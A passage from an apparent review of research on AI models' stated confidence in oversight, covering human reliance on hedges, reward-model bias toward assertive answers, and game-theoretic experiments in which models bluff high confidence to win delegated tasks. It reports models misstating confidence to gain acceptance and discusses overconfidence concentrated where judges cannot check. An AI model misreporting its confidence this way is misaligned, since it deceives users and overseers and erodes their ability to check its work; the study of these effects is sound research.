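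The case for inflating an AI's stated confidence is weak in oversight, even if the AI is more accurate than its overseer. Average accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. An overseer who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% and catch no errors. Inflation also has to stop where the AI becomes less accurate than the person, so somebody needs to know how accurate each of them is. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Their participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration and start discounting it.

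There may be an honest way to get the same benefit. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes grouping an AI's confidence into a few broad categories, with boundaries chosen to offset people's biases. For example, a user might ignore any advice stated below 80%. If answers with confidence above 70% are right 85% of the time, the interface can truthfully report 85% for that whole group, and the user will consider them all. However, the user can no longer tell a 72% answer from a 98% one.

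### When accepting a wrong answer has a cost

Most of these experiments changed what people saw, but researchers can also change what happens to people when they accept an answer. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of an AI as a repeated game. The AI gives a recommendation and signals how uncertain it is, and the user either accepts the recommendation or spends resources to verify it. In this view, people learn how to respond to the signal from the consequences of their responses, so the same "90% sure" can lead to different behaviour under different rules.

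*The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a pilot with 180 participants in which new rules gave users feedback on each item and scored their choices. People verified recommendations more often, and their blind acceptance of wrong ones fell by roughly half, a large effect compared with that of most confidence displays and hedges. Because the pilot introduced feedback and scoring together, it does not show which one mattered.

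In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiments, people checked confident advisers least. Rewarding people for checking counters that habit, so advisers gain less by overstating their confidence. But feedback on each item requires somebody to know the right answer, and overseers of a model that does new research would not know it for most of the model's output. They could still mix in tasks with known answers, provided that neither the reviewer nor the model could recognise them.

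Feedback also has a lasting effect on how people read later statements. Zhou and colleagues had other groups of 25 people play 50 rounds each. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up themselves. When confident wording always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another group, five of the first 20 replies were confident and wrong, and the wording matched the correctness of the answer in all of the remaining 30. People in that group made the correct choice in only 86% of those later rounds. A group that had instead seen five hedged but correct replies recovered to 98%.

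Zhou and colleagues regard the incomplete recovery as a harm, since people failed to benefit from confidence that had become reliable. For an overseer it is partly a safeguard, because 30 good rounds are limited evidence that a previously overconfident adviser can now be trusted. However, the group that had seen false confidence also relied on hedged answers more often (9% against the usual 3%), even though every hedged answer was wrong. The sample was small, and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out spam.

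### Lay users and indifferent models

Nearly all participants in these experiments were online workers who answered between 8 and about 100 questions for a few dollars. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job, and Kim and colleagues picked questions that most lay people could not answer. A trained overseer would have more time, more relevant knowledge and a professional reason to check. The fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues come closer to that role.

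Expertise might help less than one would hope. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each topic, and those who rated themselves higher were not significantly better at judging when GPT-3.5 was right (an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.58). But the participants were lay people rating their own knowledge, so the result may not apply to specialists. Overseers would also have to judge longer and harder material than trivia answers.

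In several of the experiments, researchers also made the AI wrong on half the questions so that they could measure responses to right and wrong answers equally well. Leading models in late 2026 are right far more often on questions like these. An overseer who rarely sees an error has less chance to learn what false confidence looks like, and may check less.

The models in these experiments also gained nothing when people believed them. Researchers wrote the hedges, assigned them at random, or used whatever confidence a model happened to produce. A model that benefits from acceptance could instead settle on whatever wording gets its answers accepted. In these experiments, some wording, such as longer explanations, already raised belief or agreement without any gain in accuracy. Work by Vodrahalli and colleagues suggests that such a search might be easy. Using data from 246 people, they found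 a two-parameter adjustment that moved new participants in two countries towards the AI's answers. They chose it to make people's final answers more accurate, but the same method would work with acceptance as the goal.

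## Why does training make models sound surer than they are?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. A common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour answers that sound sure, the reward model can learn this bias and pass it on to the language model.

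### What raters reward

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters notice errors. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group marked the errors. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked some of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. They also marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

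Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since good answers may seem more assertive.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in public datasets of human preferences, which are used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters such as "certainly" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore penalized doubt without favouring explicit claims of certainty. Penalizing doubt is enough to make a model sound sure, because readers rely on plain statements about as much as on confident ones.

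The gap was much larger in a reward model trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues had it score the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested, base versions produced more hedges than boosters, while versions trained with RLHF did the opposite.

These models are several years old, but newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

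### How reward models score a stated number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer was known to be better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. In some comparisons, the two answers differed only in this number.

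The table shows results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, as percentages calculated from the published counts. The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 in one version of the test, and in the other the score appeared unrequested.

| Comparison | Outcome counted | Prompt asks for confidence | Prompt does not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the better answer | High-confidence copy wins | 97% | 61% |
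| Two copies of the worse answer | High-confidence copy wins | 87% | 53% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Worse answer wins | 59% | 11% |
| Original pair, no confidence scores | Worse answer wins | 8% | 8% |

When the prompt asked for confidence, a high confidence score on the worse answer made ArmoRM favour it more often than not. Without the request, the score had much less effect. Seven other models gave similar results. Across all eight, the high-confidence copy of a worse answer won 59% to 94% of the time with the request and 39% to 75% without it. The bias is common, but its size depends on how a developer asks for confidence during training.

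### Why a bonus for confidence leads to certainty

Suppose a model gives an answer that is right with probability $p$, and states confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward counts only correctness, then

$$R = y, \qquad E[R] = p$$

The expected reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model gets the same expected reward whether it says 60% or 99%. This reward therefore does not train the number to match the model's actual accuracy, and the number stays where earlier training left it or drifts as a side effect of other changes.

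Now suppose the evaluator adds a bonus proportional to stated confidence, with a weight $\lambda$ greater than 0:

$$R = y + \lambda c, \qquad E[R] = p + \lambda c$$

The expected reward rises with the stated confidence $c$, so the best value of $c$ is 1, whether the answer has a 95% or a 5% chance of being right. A smaller bonus weakens the incentive to overstate confidence, but the best value is still 1.

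Penalizing confident errors doesn't necessarily fix this. As with human advisers, the result depends on the chance $d$ that the evaluator discovers an error. If the evaluator then subtracts $\kappa c$, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p + c\,\big[\lambda - (1-p)\,d\,\kappa\big]$$

This is still linear in $c$, so the best choice of $c$ is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\kappa = 1$ and an evaluator who finds a fifth of the errors, a model scores best by claiming complete certainty whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the evaluator finds every error, the threshold rises to 90%. Better checking makes false certainty rarer, but only a curved penalty, such as the one in a proper scoring rule, can make $c = p$ the best report.

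In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which stops the model from going all the way to $c = 1$. If $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty, then at the optimum the odds of one reply over another change by a factor that depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{confident}} - r_{\text{hedged}}}{\beta}\right)$$

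A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. If a model sounds confident half the time and the reward model scores confident replies 0.05 higher, training with $\beta = 0.05$ would make the model sound confident 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would sound confident 99% of the time.

Some researchers have built this incentive on purpose. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a reward that counts words such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt" and adds a bonus for them, up to a fixed limit. The bonus is the same whether or not the answer is right, and is meant to imitate human raters who favour confident replies.

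### What happened to the trained models

Leng and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. They tested each on six question sets, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons.

Ordinary PPO did not consistently harm calibration. Calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons with the starting models. It fell in the other 13, partly because the models became more accurate. However, few ordinary prompts ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores could rarely affect training.

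In another set of runs, the researchers added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. Calibration error now rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons. When Llama answered directly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its accuracy rose slightly, from 41% to 44%, but its calibration error rose from 0.46 to 0.55. These figures suggest that its average stated confidence went from about 87% to 99%. On a counting task, its accuracy was 50.3%, its calibration error 0.497 and its AUROC 0.50, the same figures as a model that always states 10 out of 10, though it had started close to that point.

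Mistral changed less than Llama. The researchers trained Mistral with one-fifth of Llama's learning rate and an initial penalty weight five times as large (0.05 versus 0.01), and either setting could explain the difference.

The best evidence that the reward models were responsible comes from an experiment in which Leng and colleagues retrained them. The retrained models gave better answers higher scores when they stated high confidence, and worse answers higher scores when they stated low confidence. When the researchers repeated the training with the same prompts, calibration error was lower than with the original reward models in all 24 comparisons.

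### Which part of post-training does the damage?

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It also tests the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives averages over the six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

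| Version | Calibration error of token probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Most of the increase came with post-training, and the chat format added a little. But the base models were already poor at stating percentages, and post-training made them worse at it. The stated figures are also worse than they would be in normal use, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones.

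The study also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, models rated the answer 18 percentage points more likely to be right when it was in the assistant's turn. The gap was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model, 11 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 35 for the larger Qwen model. It also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions.

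If models mainly tried to agree with users, one would expect the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly trust their own process, as if they must have been confident in any answer they gave. In the main experiment, though, the researchers had placed every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. An overseer can reduce the bias without retraining the model by presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure. Even then, the models were overconfident, giving four mutually exclusive options percentages that added up to well over 100%.

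Post-training has several stages, and comparing a base model with a finished one doesn't show which stage is responsible. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the cause is the switch from likelihood training to reward optimization. Likelihood training, which includes pre-training and fine-tuning on example answers, minimizes

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

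where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each token $y_t$. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Likelihood training teaches it to give A a probability of 60%. Reward optimization teaches it to answer A every time, since A earns more on average, and the probability of A approaches 100%. The model has become more accurate, but its probabilities no longer show its uncertainty.

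Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same material in three ways. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Likelihood training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
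| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Likelihood training clearly improved both calibration and discrimination. The experiment gives less support to the paper's claim that the other two methods cause overconfidence, because calibration error fell with both, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that likelihood training can repair calibration than it is of what damaged it.

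Xie and colleagues measured token probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues measured the confidence that models state as a number. Reward optimization can concentrate probability on one answer even if the reward ignores stated confidence. A bias in the reward can also inflate the stated number while the token probabilities stay accurate. This second mechanism is the more direct threat to an overseer who sees only text.

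### How overconfident are current models?

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six recent models three short exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version of the task that gave no background information, and the correlations come from four versions combined.

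| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | none detected |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | none detected |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Two models' confidence had no detectable relation to correctness, and three models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence didn't help in finding its errors.

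However, the task used only three texts, on one topic and in one language. Lee chose them because they defy stereotypes (the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer). With so few texts, one misleading answer can produce a negative correlation by itself. Lee presents the work as a case study, and it can't show how often confidence is unreliable on other tasks.

Results from broader tests are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. Within Anthropic's Sonnet series, the error fell from 0.17 for Sonnet 4 to 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6. Modern training therefore does not inevitably make models severely overconfident.

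Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers as agents answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average confidence was accurate on Lee's task, stated about 98% confidence on this one but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Together, the models gave 167 wrong answers, stating more than 80% confidence on 120 of them and less than 50% on only 15. An overseer who reviewed only answers with stated confidence below 50% would have missed over 90% of the errors.

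A model's stated confidence can still be informative on problems at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. They excluded 13 and asked it to resolve the rest. Its estimates predicted moderately well which attempts would succeed (AUROC 0.71). This is encouraging for oversight of research, where nobody knows the answer in advance, although these were forecasts made before the work, not claims about a finished proof.

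There are other signs of progress. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models check whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts are more consistent with their stated confidence than older models' verdicts are. This doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since a model can be consistently sure of a wrong one.

### Why no intent is needed

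During training, a model produces many replies to similar prompts, and some sound surer than others. If the judge scores the surer ones higher, the training algorithm makes them more likely. Over many prompts, this shapes the model's wording to exploit the judge's errors, much as deliberate persuasion would, even if nothing in the model represents its claims as exaggerated.

The same applies to scalable oversight whenever a judge's verdicts are used in training. Suppose a developer rewards a consultant each time the judge accepts its answer. If the judge accepts answers more often when the consultant states 95% confidence than when it states 60%, the difference acts as the bonus $\lambda$, although nobody wrote one into the reward. Replacing human judges with AI judges removes the problem only if the AI judges don't have a similar bias.

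The formula with the penalty also suggests that this kind of overconfidence would be hardest to find on questions that judges can't check. When judges can check an answer, $d$ is high and training discourages confident errors. When they can't, $d$ is near zero and the bonus outweighs the penalty. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart, even without any notion of being checked, could learn to be cautious on the first and certain on the second. Its calibration would then look good on benchmarks, which need known answers, and be worst on the work where overseers most need its stated confidence to be accurate. The studies above don't test this, because they too can only score answers that someone can check.

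## Would a model misstate its confidence on purpose?

Training can make a model overconfident without the model intending it. In strategic miscalibration, the model has an estimate of its chance of being right but reports a different one to influence what the listener does. At least one model does this when a prompt offers it a reward for being believed and tells it that its reports need not be true. There is much less evidence that models do it without such a prompt.

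### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no effort or resources to send and the listener can't verify it. Stated confidence often qualifies, since a model can write "95% sure" as easily as "60% sure" and the judge often can't check the answer.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want different things. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range that contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more similar.

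Suppose an answer's true chance of being right is $\omega$, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The judge wants its reliance on the answer to equal $\omega$, while the model does best when reliance is $\omega + b$. If the judge took exact figures at face value, the model would add $b$ to each of them. Having the model report a range instead can remove this incentive. For $b = 0.12$, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the judge sets its reliance at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A model whose true figure is exactly 0.26 does best with reliance of 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by naming one range over the other. A model with a lower figure does better by naming the lower range, and one with a higher figure by naming the upper range.

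The largest possible number of ranges is

$$N = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}} \,\right\rceil$$

This gives seven ranges for $b = 0.01$ and two for $b = 0.12$. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, there is only one range, so the message conveys no information.

A consultant rewarded for acceptance gains from it whether its answer is right or wrong, so its interests are even further from the judge's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth must be indifferent between all the messages it ever sends. If "95%" won more acceptances than "60%", the consultant would never say "60%".

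*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a continuum between cheap talk and theories in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Reputation moves stated confidence away from cheap talk, because a listener who discovers an error may ignore the speaker's next claim.

### A game about delegation

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti add reputation to the problem. A user has a series of tasks (two in the main analysis) and can do each one personally or delegate it to an AI agent. Doing a task personally costs effort $e$ and always succeeds. Delegating it costs a smaller fee $c$, but the agent may fail. A completed task is worth $r$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, delegating is better when

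$$rp - c > r - e, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{e - c}{r}$$

The agent earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Before each task, it learns whether its chance of success is high or low and reports "high" or "low" to the user. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often they find a task easy.

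The user can't observe the agent's honesty or ability, so the agent has a separate reputation for each. One event can raise one reputation and lower the other. For example, a report of low confidence can suggest that the agent is honest but not very able. The user has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent can do it.

Take $r = 10$, $e = 6$ and $c = 2$, so that the threshold is 0.6. Half the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. A share $s$ of agents always claims high confidence, and the rest are honest. Every agent reports "high" on easy tasks, and a share $s$ also does so on hard ones, so a high report implies a chance of success of

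$$\frac{0.9 + 0.2s}{1 + s}$$

The table shows what this does to the user, whose payoff without any agent is $10 - 6 = 4$ per task.

| Share of agents that always claim high confidence | Chance of success after a high report | Average payoff if the user accepts every high report | Average payoff if the user knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
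| 0.75 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

If all agents are honest, the user delegates the easy tasks for an average payoff of 7 and does the hard ones alone for 4, which averages 5.5. Each bluff on a hard task lowers the user's payoff by 4 points on average, because delegating it yields $10 \times 0.2 - 2 = 0$. When half the agents bluff, the user loses two-thirds of the 1.5-point gain from delegating to honest agents. When more than three-quarters bluff, a user who knows this stops delegating, even to honest agents.

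### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that, in their two-round game, the threat of losing future work doesn't keep a strategic agent honest in either round.

Suppose all agents reported truthfully and the user knew it. Every report of high confidence would then come from an easy task, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 10% of the time in the worked example. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, without harming its reputation for honesty. If it admitted low confidence, it would lose the fee and look less able. Universal honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, because the agent would do better to bluff.

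A failure damages an agent's reputation for honesty only if the user already suspects that some high reports are bluffs. The proof assumes that the user responds to each report in the best way for the current round, and it excludes final-round equilibria when both sides would prefer a different one. It also covers only an agent that earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. Developers could reward success instead, but even proper scoring rules can fail when the forecaster gains from the decision.

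### When exaggeration is full, partial or reversed

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation and on how much it values the current fee. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on this round's fee and $1 - \delta$ the weight on the next round's. A bluff on a hard task gains $\delta c$ now. If a failure would end the user's trust, the bluff also puts the next fee at risk, with an expected loss of $(1 - p_{\text{hard}})(1 - \delta)c$, where $p_{\text{hard}}$ is the chance of success on a hard task. Bluffing every time pays when

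$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta} > 1 - p_{\text{hard}}$$

With $p_{\text{hard}} = 0.2$, the agent always bluffs if $\delta$ is above 0.44.

The table gives the equilibrium for each kind of reputation, assuming the user delegates after high reports and not after low ones. The first column shows what would happen to the user's trust if every strategic agent always claimed high confidence.

| Reputation | How often strategic agents bluff on hard tasks |
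|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure | Always |
| Trust survives a success but not a failure | Always if $\delta/(1-\delta) > 1 - p_{\text{hard}}$, otherwise sometimes |
| Trust ends whatever the outcome | Always if $\delta > 0.5$, otherwise sometimes |

Partial bluffing arises because neither extreme is stable. If strategic agents never bluffed, users would forgive every failure, so an agent could bluff without losing their trust. If they always bluffed, one failure would end the user's trust. In the main form of this equilibrium, agents bluff just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about trusting them again. Agents with better reputations bluff more often, because users attribute more of their failures to bad luck.

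Hertz and colleagues found that human advisers overstated their confidence most when clients ignored them. In this game, an adviser with a good reputation also loses less by exaggerating. A long record of success is therefore not enough to show that an agent's next confident claim is honest.

An agent can also gain by reporting low confidence on a task it would probably complete, but only if the user treats low reports at least as favourably as high ones. Honest agents work against this, because they report "high" on every easy task. To reverse the meaning of the reports, strategic agents have to report "low" on easy tasks and "high" on enough of the hard ones. If the user believes that a share $h$ of agents is honest, the reversal requires

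$$\begin{aligned} &P(\text{strategic agent reports high} \mid \text{hard}) \\ &\quad - P(\text{strategic agent reports high} \mid \text{easy}) \ge \frac{h}{1 - h} \end{aligned}$$

If a quarter of agents are honest, under-reporting can benefit strategic agents only if they also claim high confidence on at least a third of hard tasks. If half or more are honest, under-reporting can't benefit them in any equilibrium. A strategic agent gains from reversing its reports because high reports on hard tasks then lead the user to do those tasks personally, so the agent avoids failures that could harm its reputation.

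### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's place. The prompt gave it the payoffs, the user's beliefs about it and its true chance of success, which was 85% or 15%. Because the prompt stated this chance, a poor estimate could not explain a misreport. The threshold for delegation was again 60%. They tested 25 combinations of reputation for honesty and ability and four values of $\delta$, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

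The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It reported its confidence truthfully on 98% of the easy tasks, so almost all of its misreports overstated its confidence.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it did so 72% of the time. The researchers attribute this to pessimism about the user. In states where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated a 68% chance of delegation on average. It also expected a failure to cost it the next fee even when its reputation was secure. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken expectations. It had to state its expected payoffs before reporting, and when the payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time.

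The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling it how likely it was to succeed. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
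| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers stated at 0.90 or more | 87% | 74% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, and confidence became about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Higher stated confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase, and the rest comes from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain. Shortening the game prompt, allowing longer answers or removing the instruction to reason first didn't eliminate the drop.

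The loss of discrimination between correct and incorrect answers is better evidence that the game changed the model's reporting. In the game, 56% of its confidence reports were exactly 1.0. An overseer who accepted answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more would have seen almost the same average confidence in both conditions (about 0.98), but twice the error rate in the game.

### What the user loses

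To estimate how much users lose to this behaviour, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's reporting rates from the first experiment with a mathematical model of the user. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, lost 68% of the value that honest agents would have added. The researchers call part of this loss exploitation, which a sophisticated user could avoid by knowing how often strategic agents bluff and responding optimally. They call the rest information destruction, which affects every user because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

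The worked example shows both parts. When all agents bluff, the naive user gets 3.5 points per task instead of the 5.5 that honest agents would provide. A user who knows about the bluffing stops delegating and gets 4.0, which recovers 0.5 of the lost points but not the other 1.5. When half the agents bluff, knowing about it recovers nothing, because accepting high reports is still the best policy.

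In the experiment, information destruction made up 71% of the loss, or about 48% of the potential gains. Its share of the loss rose from 59% when the user thought 10% of agents were honest to 95% when the user thought 90% were. Warning overseers that a model exaggerates would therefore recover only part of the loss. Recovering the rest would require more informative reports or another way to check the work.

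Knowing about the bluffing can hurt a user who misjudges the agents' ability. When every agent was strategic and more than 73% were highly able, a user who knew the reporting rates did worse than the naive user, because they underestimated the agents and delegated too little. If fewer than 64% were highly able, though, the naive user did worse than with no agent.

The 68% figure is an average over an evenly spaced grid of reputations, which may not resemble any real population of agents. About two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, which the researchers never ran. They assumed that strategic agents always bluff in that round. For less able agents, they used the bluffing rates of an agent described as highly able, although the model bluffed 11 points less in a test where the prompt described it as less able.

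### Strategy or obedience?

The prompt in these experiments came close to being an instruction to report falsely. It instructed the model to maximize its payoff, included the words "You are STRATEGIC", and stated that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true probability. A cooperative model might bluff under these instructions just because it was playing its assigned role.

Some results suggest the model was doing more than role-playing. A model that took "strategic" to mean "dishonest" would have misreported easy tasks too, but this one rarely did. It also bluffed about 12 to 16 percentage points more often in the states where the user could trust it, when the current fee mattered most. This shows that the model can work out which false reports serve a goal, but the goal came from the prompt.

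Other results look more like obedience. At nine of the 25 reputations, no report affects the agent's payoff in equilibrium, yet the model still bluffed on 47% of hard tasks, compared with about 61% at the others. However, the model bluffed less than the equilibrium assumes, so a user who knew its actual rates would still have delegated after high reports in half of those cases, which weakens this evidence. Stronger evidence comes from prompts that gave the payoffs but didn't explain what the user wanted. Given these prompts, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, and reported low confidence on easy tasks to win the work.

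The wording of the prompt also changed how often the model bluffed. The researchers tested several versions, all with the same payoffs and reputations.

| What the prompt included | Bluffing on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| An explanation of what each side knows | 86% |
| Also, a statement that the user is rational | 83% |
| Also, a request to predict the user's response | 71% |
| No such request, but an instruction to consider both rounds | 62% |
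| A request to state the payoffs of each report first | 56% |

The headline result comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. Bluffing by the same model in the same game varied by 30 points across prompts, so no single figure describes the model's tendency to bluff.

Several changes to the experiment would help show whether a model misstates its confidence strategically or out of obedience to the prompt. One version could keep the fee but remove the "strategic" label and the permission to misreport. Another could keep the wording but pay the agent only when it succeeds and charge it for failures, so that bluffing on hard tasks loses money. A model that responds to incentives should then stop bluffing, while one playing a dishonest role might continue. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) similarly recommends holding the tasks fixed and changing only the wording of the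 incentive.

Such tests also need to control for tone. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when prompts included cues about attitude, three small models stated higher confidence, and that confidence was less closely associated with their token probabilities. Those prompts didn't offer a payoff, so the game-like wording of a test could have a similar effect even on a model that ignores the incentives.

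The game also differs from scalable oversight. Its user was a formula that applied probability theory perfectly, whereas people often fail to check confident advisers. The user learned the outcome of every delegated task, but an overseer may never discover that an accepted answer was wrong, which would make bluffing safer for the model. The game most closely resembles AI-assisted review in which a person either accepts a model's work or redoes it. The results don't carry over directly to debate, where an opponent can challenge the agent's claims.

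### Behaviour without an instruction to mislead

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a version of Sobel and Crawford's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to act on that exact number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver acted on the number plus a bias $b$. Some prompts told the model to maximize its payoff, some stressed honesty, and some only described the payoffs.

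The models usually reported the true number plus $b$. At $b = 0.01$, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximize their payoff or to be honest made very little difference. So they biased their reports in their own favour without being told to, although the prompt told them what their interests were. Some may also have taken the message as a request for the action they preferred.

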